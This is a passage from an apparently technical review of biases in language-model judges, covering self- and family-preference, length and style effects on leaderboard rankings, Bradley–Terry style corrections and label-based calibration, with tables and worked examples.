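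Telling judges who wrote each text has had mixed effects. Panickssery and colleagues tested this on two datasets. In one, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred whichever summary was labelled as its own, even when the label was wrong. The other showed no clear effect. When Ansari and colleagues named the author of every answer, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Judges evidently favour their own answers even without names, so hiding names does little to prevent the bias.

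A judge's preference for its own name is also separate from a preference for its own text. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models favoured the name of whichever model they identified as at the time. That preference would affect a judge mainly when it sees who wrote each answer.

### Familiar wording

Wataoka and colleagues, whose study first appeared in 2024, offered a different explanation. Judges may prefer any text that they find easy to predict, and a model's own text is usually easy for it to predict. The standard measure is perplexity:

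perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A text's perplexity measures how predictable it is to a particular model, with lower values meaning more predictable. If the model gives every token (a word or part of a word) in the text a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4.

The researchers sorted pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with the voters'. Four of six open models favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than the voters did. For most of the six, the pattern was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers, which suggests that predictability matters more than authorship.

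The evidence has two weak points. The researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias. And one of the four models, oasst-pythia-12b, tended to undervalue its own answers, which is hard to explain if models prefer predictable text and find their own text predictable.

*Who Judges Matters* extended the test to related models from the open Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. Judges assigned text from their own family an average log-probability of −0.69 per token (a perplexity of about 2), compared with −1.38 (about 4) for text from other families. When the researchers added predictability to their statistical model, the estimated preference for the judge's own family fell by 61%. They stress that this does not show that familiarity causes 61% of the bias. Two related models may have learned the same standard for a good answer, which would lead them both to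 predict such answers more easily and to rate them more highly.

Experiments that rewrite text are more informative, because they change the style directly. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured self-preference against the verdicts of other models. Żatuchin's review, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), reports that rewriting both answers in one style reduced this self-preference by a third to a half. Mahbub and Feng rewrote only the rival's answer, in the judge's style, and self-preference increased. Their task was also different, because the answers they compared disagreed about a fact.

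Żatuchin also reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, scientific paper or film. The models chose the model-written product descriptions 26 to 59 points more often than people did. But they chose their own text only 1.9 points more often than expected from that text's general appeal and their general liking for model-written text. The 95% interval ran from −0.8 to 4.6 points, so the data are compatible with a small self-preference or none.

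This result is evidence against the idea that models especially like their own style, but the design may have hidden some of the effect. No model had to choose between its own text and another model's. Both descriptions also used the same facts about the same item, which left little room for the judge to prefer one because it agreed with the content.

In an earlier experiment in the same review, models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a source and one written by a model. They relied on their own passages 14.8 points more than expected. Żatuchin points out that a model's own passage usually repeats claims the model would make anyway, so the experiment cannot separate a preference for the model's own text from agreement with what the text says.

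### Family preference

Family preference is a judge's tendency to favor the output of related models, usually those from the same company or series, as well as its own. Replacing a judge with another model from the same family therefore does not make the evaluation independent.

In *Who Judges Matters*, a judge divides one point of support between the two candidates in each comparison. The paper tests whether a model family gets more support from its own judge than from the other three judges. If it instead compared the support a judge gives its own family and other families, differences in quality could easily distort the result, because a strong family deserves more support.

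| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Family preference | Result of the obvious test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 points | +16.0 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 points | +5.6 points |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 points | +5.7 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 points | −0.4 points |

Qwen and Yi favor answers from their own model families by the same amount. The obvious test makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost neutral because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. Adding human verdicts on a subset of the pairs did not reduce the estimated preference. In 55% of pairs, the judge's choice changed with the order of the answers. The researchers recorded these pairs as ties, so position bias may have hidden some of the preference.

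Spiliopoulou and colleagues found family preference in the GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral. *Who Judges Matters* did find it in Llama, but Llama's preference was the smallest in that study, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 6.0 points, so the two results may be closer than they look. The studies also used different versions of Llama, and one used scores while the other used pairwise choices.

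In Ansari and colleagues' study, judges ranked the two answers from their own model family an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it does not show how much of the preference extends to the related model. Żatuchin found no sign of a preference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but two models are too few to rule one out.

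### One model, opposite results

Some findings conflict even for the same judge. Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points on general knowledge, slightly disfavoured them in maths, and chose its own answers 15 points less often than the baseline in Yang and colleagues' open-ended test. It may favour answers that match its own factual claims but rate other models' prose above its own. If so, its self-preference would depend on whether the answers differ mainly in content or in style.

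The results for Claude conflict too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured itself in the regression study, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models in the test with equally good answers. The two versions may differ, but the choice of measure can also reverse the direction of the measured bias. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked its own medical answers 0.65 places higher than the other judges did, yet gave them slightly lower scores than those judges did. The two measures diverged further for GPT-5.6 Terra, which scored its own answers 0.75 points out of 5 lower than the other judges did but ranked them above 94% of competing answers. Terra probably marks all answers strictly, which lowers its scores but cannot affect its rankings.

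Researchers also disagree about whether reasoning before the verdict reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to prefer their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit, and in Qwen models the bias often increased. *Beyond the Surface* found that reasoning models were not necessarily less biased than ordinary ones. The first two studies measured self-preference differently. Chen and colleagues counted every vote for the judge's own wrong answer, so a judge that got better at spotting any model's mistakes would seem less biased. Roytburg and colleagues subtracted the votes for other models' wrong answers, which removes that general improvement and leaves only the difference between how the judge treats its own mistakes and how it treats those of other models.

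## How these biases change rankings of AI systems

A judge's preference for long answers or its own writing changes a ranking only if it helps some systems more than others. To measure this effect, researchers add up the judge's verdicts on each system and compare the resulting ranking with one from human votes.

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, did so with 48 judges and 63 systems. Each system answered 500 difficult instructions, and every judge scored every answer, which produced about 1.5 million scores. Eight of the judges were reward models. The other 40 were ten language models, each used with four prompts:

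- Give the answer a mark from 0 to 100.
- Rate it in words, from "Very Bad" to "Very Good".
- Say yes or no to whether it is good. The probability of "yes" became the score.
- Compare it with an answer from an early version of GPT-4, which was the opponent for every system.

The human ranking came from about 300,000 Chatbot Arena votes on hard English prompts and included 59 of the systems. Qwen2.5 72B came closest to it, with a Kendall's tau of 0.83 when it rated answers in words. Even so, it put about 9% of pairs of systems in the opposite order from the human ranking. The prompt mattered almost as much as the model. Mistral Large, for example, had a tau of 0.81 when it rated answers in words, but only 0.37 when its score was the probability of "yes".

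Judges with better single verdicts did not always produce better rankings of AI systems. Gera and colleagues compared their results with RewardBench, which checks single verdicts, and the two benchmarks ordered the judges differently. This difference would be expected if a ranking depends on which systems a judge's mistakes favour as well as on how many mistakes it makes. But the prompts were not identical, and some developers may have tuned their reward models to do well on RewardBench, either of which could also have caused the difference.

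### Bias towards particular systems

Gera and colleagues measured a judge's bias towards a system by comparing win rates:

bias towards A = average, over A's opponents, of (A's win rate according to the judge − A's win rate according to people)

Suppose people give system A win rates of 60%, 50% and 40% against three opponents, and the judge gives it 70%, 55% and 45%. The differences are 10, 5 and 5 points, so the judge's average bias in favor of A is about 7 points.

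Many judges also exaggerated the gap between strong and weak systems. When people preferred one system in about 80% of comparisons, Llama 3.1 405B usually preferred it in more than 90%. The researchers call this decisiveness and describe it with a number, *α*. At α = 1, the judge's win rates follow the human ones. At α = 3, a human win rate of 60% becomes 68% and one of 80% becomes 94%. When α is below 1, the judge's win rates are closer to 50% than the human ones.

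Decisiveness alone cannot reverse the order of two systems, because a 50% win rate stays at 50%. The researchers therefore removed its effect before calculating each judge's bias towards every system. They summarised each judge's biases by their standard deviation, which is large when the judge treats systems very unevenly.

| Judge and type of score | Kendall's tau | Decisiveness (α) | Spread of bias |
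|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, rating in words | 0.82 | 4.76 | 7.9 points |
| GPT-4o, comparison | 0.81 | 3.07 | 8.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, probability of "yes" | 0.74 | 0.60 | 6.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B, comparison | 0.73 | 3.58 | 11.2 points |
| Mixtral 8x22B, comparison | 0.64 | 1.50 | 14.0 points |
| Mistral Large, probability of "yes" | 0.37 | 1.17 | 12.3 points |

All the rankings in the table come from Bradley–Terry fits, which is why Qwen's tau is slightly below its best result.

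Across the 48 judges, the spread of bias had a correlation of −0.56 with tau, so judges with more uneven bias tended to rank systems less accurately. Part of that correlation is built in, because both figures compare the judge with the same human votes. Llama 3.1 8B had the smallest spread, yet it ranked systems less accurately than Qwen. Its win rates were so close together that even a small bias could change the order.

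Most judges shared some biases. They often ranked Athene-70B first, well above what the human votes justified. GPT-4-0613, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. Self-preference was less consistent. Llama 3.1 70B overrated its own answers by 16 points when it rated them in words, but not when it scored them out of 100.

These figures measure how far the judges depart from Arena voters, who may be biased themselves. The voters and judges also saw different questions. Gera and colleagues chose this set of Arena votes because its prompts resemble the 500 instructions, but a system that does better on one set than the other would still appear to benefit or suffer from bias.

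### When wrong scores give the right order

A judge can score every system inaccurately and still rank them correctly. *Judging the Judges*, by Thakur and colleagues, reports a clear case. Nine systems answered 400 trivia questions, and each judge marked the answers right or wrong by comparing them with a list of accepted answers. People agreed with each other almost perfectly on this task, so the judges' errors were easy to identify.

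Some judges that agreed with people on more than 90% of answers still gave systems scores that differed from the human scores by more than 10 points. Mistral 7B, a small open model, had a chance-corrected agreement with people of only 0.66, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4 Turbo. Yet its ranking of the nine systems had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking. A simple program that accepted any answer containing one of the listed answers reached a correlation of 0.99. Thakur and colleagues compare such judges to a strict teacher who marks everyone down but still ranks the class correctly.

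Their model of leniency shows how this works. A judge gives the correct verdict with probability *c*. Otherwise it guesses, and it accepts the answer with probability *l*:

judged score = c × true score + (1 − c) × l

For Mistral 7B, the estimates are c = 0.70 and l = 0.87. A system with a true score of 60% would get 68%, and one with a true score of 80% would get 82%. The weaker system gains 8 points and the stronger one gains 2, but their order stays the same because the judge applies the same rule to both, and a higher true score always produces a higher judged score.

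A judge can rank two systems in the wrong order when the way it guesses depends on which system wrote the answer. Suppose that when the judge is guessing, it accepts 87% of the answers from system A, which sound confident, but only 50% of those from system B. If A's true score is 75% and B's is 80%, the judge will give A 79% and B 71%. A preference for length, formatting or the judge's own style can cause the same gap in acceptance rates if only one of the systems writes that way.

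Thakur and colleagues' task left little room for such preferences because the answers were short, the judges were given the accepted answers, and the systems ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo. Most judges still had trouble ranking the weaker systems. Gemma 2B, the judge with the lowest chance-corrected agreement, overrated some systems and badly underrated others.

### Five judges and nine chatbots

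*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* tested whether rankings also hold for open-ended conversation. The researchers preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses, prompt and analysis before collecting the results. They expected judges to disagree with people on many individual verdicts but to rank systems similarly, with a median tau above 0.8.

Five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compared answers in 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles from 2025. Each battle had a human vote for one of the two answers. The judges compared every pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie.

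The median tau was 0.67, so the hypothesis failed. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to the voters' ranking. GPT-6 Luna put 15 of the 36 pairs of systems in the wrong order, close to the 18 expected from a random ranking. Without Luna, the median would have been 0.78, still below the threshold.

The researchers then checked which companies' systems each judge favoured. The table shows how many points higher or lower each company's systems scored with each judge than with voters, counting a win as 100 and a tie as 50. The columns follow the voters' ranking, in which Google and OpenAI shared the top four places and Anthropic's three systems came last.

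| Judge | Tau | Google | OpenAI | Alibaba | Mistral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −6.2 | −10.5 | −11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −3.2 | −6.6 | −10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −16.9 | −15.4 | +7.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −19.0 | −15.9 | +10.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −14.5 | −12.5 | +24.5 |

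The two judges with the best rankings did not have the smallest biases. Flash-Lite favoured its own company's systems more strongly than any other judge did, but voters also ranked those systems near the top. It also raised OpenAI's systems and lowered Anthropic's, which widened gaps that the voters had found. This widening resembles the decisiveness described in *JuStRank*, and noise in the human votes could explain part of it. If voters often choose carelessly, the win rates from their votes will be closer to 50% than those from a more consistent judge.

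Opus and Sonnet's preferences changed the order because they favored systems that voters had ranked at the bottom. Both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters ranked it seventh. A judge can therefore reach a tau of 0.89 while strongly preferring a company whose systems are already ahead, and the same preference would distort the ranking more if those systems fell behind.

The low correlations do not prove that the judges were biased. The researchers simulated judges that disagreed with people as often as the real ones did, but at random. All five observed values of tau fell within the range these simulations produced. With only nine systems, random mistakes can change a ranking about as much as systematic ones.

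The researchers say that the company preferences reveal systematic disagreement. The evidence for this is convincing for Opus, which raised systems at both the top and the bottom of the voters' ranking and lowered those in the middle. It is less convincing for Luna's 24.5 points in favour of Anthropic, because a judge that picked winners at random would give every system a win rate of 50%, and so would also seem to favour the systems that voters liked least. However, random verdicts could explain all 24.5 points only if voters had given Anthropic's systems a win rate as low as about 25%. They also don't explain why Luna marked down the Alibaba and Mistral systems, which were in the middle of the ranking.

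Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so its results may be a poor guide to its best performance. It is also unclear whether Haiku is a better judge than Opus or its preferences are just closer to those of Arena voters. The researchers suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, but they did not test this.

More verdicts did not bring Sonnet, Opus and Luna into line with voters on every pair of systems. The researchers took the 23 pairs where the human vote was at least 10 points from an even split and drew repeated samples of 25, 50 or 100 battles. They considered a sample size sufficient if at least 95% of the samples favoured the same system as the full set of human votes. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed 25 verdicts for 22 of the 23 pairs, while human votes needed 50 or more for eight pairs. Sonnet did not meet the standard at any sample size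 on six pairs, Opus on eight and Luna on 16.

### Estimating the biases in MT-Bench

In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026), researchers tried to separate several biases in the MT-Bench verdicts. They extended the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = (θ_A − θ_B) + γ + (λ_A − λ_B) + βL

Here *θ* is a system's strength, *γ* is the advantage of being shown first, *λ* is the judge's bias in favour of a system, *L* is the standardised difference in length, and *β* is the effect of that difference. The full model also lets the position effect vary between judges and includes scores given to single answers.

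| Bias | Estimate | 95% interval | Chance of winning against an equal system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being shown first | −0.165 | −0.253 to +0.076 | 46% |
| One unit more length | +0.163 | +0.058 to +0.268 | 54% |
| Belonging to the judge's family | +0.411 | none given | 60% |

The ranking from this model had a tau of 0.80 with the ranking from an ordinary fit to the same data, so the two disagreed on the order of about one pair of systems in ten. The order can therefore depend on the assumptions of the analysis. Katoch and colleagues did not check the new ranking against an independent ranking of the same systems, so we don't know whether it is better.

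Only the length effect has an interval that excludes zero. Katoch and colleagues describe the position bias as confirmed, but its printed interval is compatible with no bias or a small one in the other direction. The plus sign on the upper limit may be a misprint, since a limit of −0.076 would put the estimate in the middle of the interval, as it is for length. The corrected interval would exclude zero.

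The family preference is the largest estimate and the hardest to interpret. For a single judge, a system's strength θ and the judge's preference λ appear only as a sum, so a high win rate could mean that the system is strong or that the judge favours it. Separating them requires other judges, human votes or an additional assumption. Katoch and colleagues describe the comparisons as GPT-4's verdicts but also report variation across judges, so it is unclear how they separated strength from preference. They also write that systems related to the judge moved up the most after the correction. Removing a bias in favour of those systems should have moved them down, unless the other corrections outweighed it.

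### Do several judges solve the problem?

A natural check on an unreliable judge is to repeat the comparison with a judge from another company. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* tested this with Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite on the 23 pairs of systems where human votes showed a statistically significant winner. Two judges counted as reaching a conclusion only if both found the same significant winner.

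| Judges | Pairs with a conclusion | Conclusions that matched voters |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna | 8 | 7 |

Adding a second judge removed most of Luna's errors but left 15 of the 23 pairs undecided. It did not help Haiku and Flash-Lite, which both made the same single mistake. Without human votes, no one could tell these cases apart, because agreement between two judges looks equally convincing whether or not they share an error.

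A larger panel can average out preferences that differ between judges. Averaging the five judges' preferences in the company table reduces the advantage for Anthropic's systems to about 4 points, because Haiku and Flash-Lite offset much of the favouritism of the other three. But the mean for the Alibaba and Mistral systems is still about −12 points, because all five judges scored those systems lower than voters did. Adding more judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would probably not remove this penalty. However, voters may have overrated these systems.

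The majority verdict of the five judges put four pairs of systems in the wrong order, fewer than Opus, Sonnet or Luna alone but more than Haiku or Flash-Lite. A panel therefore offers some protection against choosing a bad judge, though a developer who knew which judge was best would do better to use it alone.

Verdicts on individual battles also suggest that judges share errors. In the 2,351 battles in which Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite each picked a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. But each battle had only one voter, and a careless vote makes every competent judge look wrong. Two later checks suggest that such votes explain a good part of the overlap. The three judges shared only one wrong conclusion about which of two systems was better, and they disagreed with voters together less often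 when the systems were further apart.

In September 2026, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) published *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, in which twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from that year. Its main result is that the judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did. That is a relative increase, so if voters chose a model's answer in 40% of its battles, the model would choose it in 68%. Most judges also favoured closely related models, and they agreed with each other far more often than with the voter.

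*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* also highlights Arena's finding that when all twelve judges picked the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Unanimous judges are thus a poor guide to what a given voter will prefer, but the figure does not show who was wrong. If the judges were always right in these battles, voters chose the worse answer 39% of the time. Agreement would also be about 60% if the judges were right in 70% of the battles, voters were right in 76%, and the two groups made mistakes independently.

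### Systems tuned to the judge that ranks them

Developers use judges to improve their systems as well as to rank them. Gera and colleagues point out that training methods often rely on language-model judges and reward models to choose between answers. Several reward models in *JuStRank* were among the best at ranking systems, so the same model could plausibly help to train a system and later rank it.

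A simple case shows why this is circular. Suppose a developer generates 16 answers to each question and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. The quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the judge's biases unrelated to quality add independent variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The judge is fairly good, since its scores have a correlation of 0.89 with quality. If both quantities follow a normal distribution, the chosen answer will on average score 1.97 points above the mean. Better quality accounts for 1.58 points of this gain, and the judge's biases account for the other 0.39.

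Suppose a rival developer uses the same method with a different judge, whose biases are equally strong but unrelated to the first judge's. The rival system's answers also improve by 1.58 points in quality, but the first judge adds nothing to its score for matching the other judge's biases. If the first judge ranks both systems, the first system has an undeserved lead of 0.39 points. It would rank higher even if the rival's answers were 0.3 points better.

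The judge's agreement rate from before the tuning would not reveal this problem, because it was measured on ordinary answers, and the developer has since selected answers that the judge tends to overrate. Selecting from more answers, or training the system on the selected ones, can make the problem worse.

Developers can tune a system to a judge by changing its prompt, without any training. In Dubois and colleagues' AlpacaEval test, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate rose when its prompt asked for as much detail as possible. A developer who chose prompts by win rate would choose this one, and the system would then score higher on a leaderboard that used the same judge.

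Human votes can create a similar loop. In October 2026, Arena reported that it had trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev partly on five million votes from its own users. The system then reached second place on Arena's live leaderboard for image generators. The live votes are new, so the gain means that Arena users prefer the images, but it is weaker evidence that the images are better for other people or by other standards, because the training and the ranking draw on the same kind of voter.

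Arena also offers AutoEval, a reward model trained on millions of such votes. The company says AutoEval predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model that predicts votes well also tends to reproduce the voters' biases. If a developer uses AutoEval to choose between versions of a system, the chosen version may do well on Arena's leaderboard partly because it suits those biases.

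Researchers can check whether a system has adapted to the biases of the judge used in tuning by scoring it before and after tuning with a judge that had no part in the process. If the gain is much smaller than with the original judge, the system probably has adapted. A similar gain is reassuring only if the two judges have different biases. If both reward empty elaboration, for example, a system that has learned to elaborate will appear to improve with either one.

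## What it takes to correct a ranking for judge bias

If a judge favours long answers, one remedy is to estimate how much length affects its verdicts and subtract that effect. Ranking methods often do this by adding length or formatting as variables in the Bradley–Terry model. Whether the correction improves the ranking depends on how those features relate to quality, which is impossible to determine from the verdicts alone.

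### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry model

The best-known correction of this kind is Chatbot Arena's style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group behind the site, applied it to human votes:

log-odds that A beats B = θ_A − θ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Here *θ* is a system's strength. The four *z* terms are the differences between the two answers in length, headings, lists and bold passages, and each *γ* is the effect of one of them. The method divides each difference by the total for both answers, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60, or 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (20/1,020, or 0.02). It then puts the differences on a common scale, fits the model and ranks systems by *θ* alone.

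Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, so one unit of extra length gave an answer a 56% chance of beating an otherwise equal one. The coefficient for lists was only 0.031. When LMSYS left length out of the model, the figure for lists rose to 0.111, probably because longer answers tend to contain more lists. The size of each effect thus depends on which other features the model includes, and so do the corrected ranks:

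| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Style control, like AlpacaEval's correction, can remove credit that a fuller answer deserves. LMSYS gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate.

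Arena's *Sentiment Control* extends the method to emoji and tone, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify each reply's tone. With these controls, Grok-3 fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena suggests may be because some users ask a chatbot to "roast" them. For those users a harsh tone is part of a good answer, so controlling for tone penalises a system for doing what they asked. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another leaderboard that makes similar corrections and also adjusts for loading time.

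### Why verdicts alone cannot separate quality from bias

With model judges, the same approach can fail completely. Xu and colleagues studied judges that compare a fixed set of answers, each of which is either plain or elaborated. Their model is

log-odds that the judge picks a over b = θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ

where *θ* is an answer's quality, *x* is 1 for an elaborated answer and 0 for a plain one, *c* is the judge's preference for elaboration, and *κ* is the advantage of the first slot. Showing each pair in both orders reveals κ, so it can be left aside here.

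Suppose answer A is elaborated, answer B is plain, and the judge picks A 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. Two explanations fit equally well:

| | Quality of A | Quality of B | Preference for elaboration (c) | Predicted log-odds for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge is biased | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 |
| A is better | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 + 0 = 1 |

A third explanation, that A is worse than B by 1 and c is 2, also predicts 73%, so the verdicts are compatible with A being better than B, equal to it or worse.

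Adding more answers does not help. Suppose C is also elaborated, loses to A 73% of the time, and ties with B on average. Its quality is −1 if c is 1, and 0 if c is 0. Both sets of values predict the same result for every pair. In general, we can add any amount *δ* to the quality of every elaborated answer and subtract δ from c without changing any prediction, because the quality difference between a and b changes by δ(x_a − x_b) and the bias term changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

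More comparisons of the same answers would measure the 73% more precisely, but they wouldn't show which of the three explanations is right, because all three predict exactly that figure. Xu and colleagues confirmed this with 48 sets of real verdicts. They fixed c at different values, refitted the answers' qualities each time and checked how well the model matched the verdicts. The fit was equally good at every value, in sets of 240 comparisons and in sets of 6,320.

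Statistical software can still return a single value for c, because such models usually include a penalty on large estimates. With Xu and colleagues' usual penalties, the fit would assign 0.83 of A's advantage to bias and 0.17 to quality, even with unlimited data. If the penalty on c were ten times stronger, the fit would assign 0.33 to bias and 0.67 to quality. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so the choice of penalty determines the "debiased" result.

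If the penalty on c is weak, the correction treats most of the apparent quality associated with elaboration as bias. This is correct only if elaborated answers are, on average, no better than plain ones.

The family preference that Katoch and colleagues estimated on MT-Bench has the same problem, and some of that preference could come from the penalty in their model. They are more optimistic about such corrections, and in their simulations the corrected model usually recovered the true ranking from fewer comparisons than simple averages did. But the simulation results could be checked against a known ranking, which MT-Bench lacks.

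### Showing the same content in two versions

A tester can measure c by writing a plain version of A that makes the same statements and having the judge compare it with the elaborated original. The two versions have the same quality, so θ cancels, leaving only c and the position effect. If the judge picks the elaborated version 73% of the time, c is 1, and A and B must be equally good. If it picks each version half the time, c is 0 and A is better than B.

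Xu and colleagues tried this with four open models as judges. They measured how much less probable the verdicts became when they moved c by up to 1 from its best estimate. With eight pairs of versions, the verdicts became about 49,000 times less probable, a difference of 10.8 on a natural-log scale. With 40 pairs, the difference was 172.7. When they analysed the same verdicts without specifying which answers shared content, the difference was zero. The extra information comes from knowing that two versions have equal quality.

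The tester has to check this assumption of equality, as in any perturbation test. If the elaboration helps readers, c will include a benefit that the answer deserves. The method also assumes that the preference is equally strong for every answer. A value measured on answers with a few empty clauses may not apply to answers that are three times as long.

### When the correction helps and when it hurts

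Most datasets have no such pairs, so a correction has to rely on some assumption about how the feature relates to quality. Xu and colleagues tested corrections on data with known rankings or labels:

| Data | Judge | Result without correction | Result with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with controlled accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 82% |
| Answers with controlled accuracy | GPT-4o mini | 56% | 76% |
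| Answers with controlled accuracy | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 87% |
| LLMBar, Neighbor subset | GPT-4o mini | 58% | 86% |
| LLMBar, Natural subset | GPT-4o mini | 94% | 93% |
| SummEval, news summaries | not stated | 52% | 43% |
| Nectar, chatbot answers | not stated | 58% | 52% |

The LLMBar figures measure agreement with human labels, and the others measure how many of the truly best answers the judge's ranking put at the top.

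The assumption held for the controlled answers because they were designed to make elaboration almost unrelated to accuracy. The correction helped the judges that favored elaboration and slightly hurt Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the opposite bias. For the judges that favored elaboration, the simpler method of subtracting the effect of length after the fit worked just as well, but order swapping did not help.

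The correction on LLMBar's Neighbor subset was fitted to the human labels, so the large gain there does not show that a correction without labels would have worked. The labels favoured the longer answer in only 13% of pairs, so ignoring the judge and always picking the shorter answer would agree with about 87% of them. Agreement after the correction was 86%, which is no better.

On SummEval, longer summaries tended to have higher human scores, and the correction removed part of that real difference. Nectar is weaker evidence that the correction does harm, because its reference rankings come from GPT-4. If GPT-4 favours detail more than it should, a correction that improved the ranking would look like a mistake.

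In simulations, the correction helped less as quality and elaboration became more closely correlated, and eventually it did harm. The correlation at which it started to do harm ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, and was higher when the judge's bias was stronger or there were more answers. Since the correlation between quality and elaboration depends on the unknown true quality, no fixed threshold can show whether to apply the correction.

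Xu and colleagues therefore propose a check with a few trusted labels. The tester obtains reference labels for a small number of pairs and applies the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the original. The researchers tested this on sets of answers where the correction would help and others where it would hurt:

| Trusted labels | Applied when it would help | Applied when it would hurt |
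|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 2 of 6,000 trials |
| 10 | 34% | 0 of 6,000 trials |
| 20 | 49% | 0 of 6,000 trials |
| 40 | 59% | 0 of 6,000 trials |

The trials reused 60 sets of answers, so the true rate of harmful decisions could be as high as 6% even where the trials recorded none. The low figures in the middle column are also puzzling, because the two rankings would often tie with only five labels, and the stated rule applies the correction after a tie. The researchers may have instead required a clear improvement before applying it.

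The check is safe but conservative. With 40 labels, it raised the share of accurate answers in the top five from 61% to 76%, while always applying the correction raised it to 85%. Forty labels from a stronger model would cost about 14 cents, but the check cannot detect a bias that the stronger model shares.

### When a system's answers vary in length

The proof covers items that each have one fixed value of the feature, but a leaderboard ranks systems, and a system's answers can vary in length from question to question. This variation, which both AlpacaEval's regression and Arena's style control use, allows length to be separated statistically from the system's overall strength.

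Suppose system A elaborates on half its questions and system B never does. If A wins 73% of comparisons when it elaborates and 50% when it doesn't, the fit gives c = 1 and equal strengths. If A wins 73% in both cases, the fit gives c = 0 and makes A stronger by 1. The two explanations now predict different verdicts, so more data can distinguish them. Cai and colleagues point out that position effects can be estimated for a similar reason, since the order of the answers can change between comparisons.

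But the length coefficient measures how strongly length is associated with winning, which is not necessarily a bias. Treating it as one assumes that, for a given pair of systems, a longer answer is no better relative to its opponent than a shorter one. A might write longer answers only to questions where it has found a good solution. An unbiased judge would then also prefer A 73% of the time on those questions and 50% on the rest. The correction would rank A and B equally, although A gave better answers to half the questions.

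Style control also uses one length coefficient for all systems. If one system pads its answers while another uses the extra length for useful explanation, the correction will penalise the padding too little and the explanation too much. Randomly assigning length would be more informative, and LMSYS planned such trials, but they would still need equally good short and long versions to isolate bias.

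### Combining many verdicts with a few labels

Reference labels can also correct a judge's score without any assumption about what causes its bias. The idea is to measure the judge's average error on a small labelled sample and subtract it from the judge's average score on a much larger one. This method is called prediction-powered inference:

estimate = judge's average on N unlabelled items + (label average − judge's average) on n labelled items

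In the earlier example, system A's true win rate is 49%, the judge gives it 59%, and the judge agrees with people on 90% of comparisons. If people label 200 random comparisons and pick A in 98, while the judge picks A in 118, the judge overstates A's win rate in that sample by 20 out of 200, or 10 percentage points. If the judge then gives A 59% on 100,000 further comparisons, subtracting the 10 points gives a corrected estimate of 49%.

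The labelled sample is small, so the corrected estimate is uncertain, but less so than an estimate from the labels alone. With 200 labels, the correction reduces the standard error from about 3.5 points to about 2.1. The judge matches the label on 90% of comparisons, so the difference between them varies less than the label itself.

If the judge is poor, however, subtracting its errors can add more noise than it removes. A weight *w* solves this problem:

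estimate = label average + w × (judge's average on N items − judge's average on n items)

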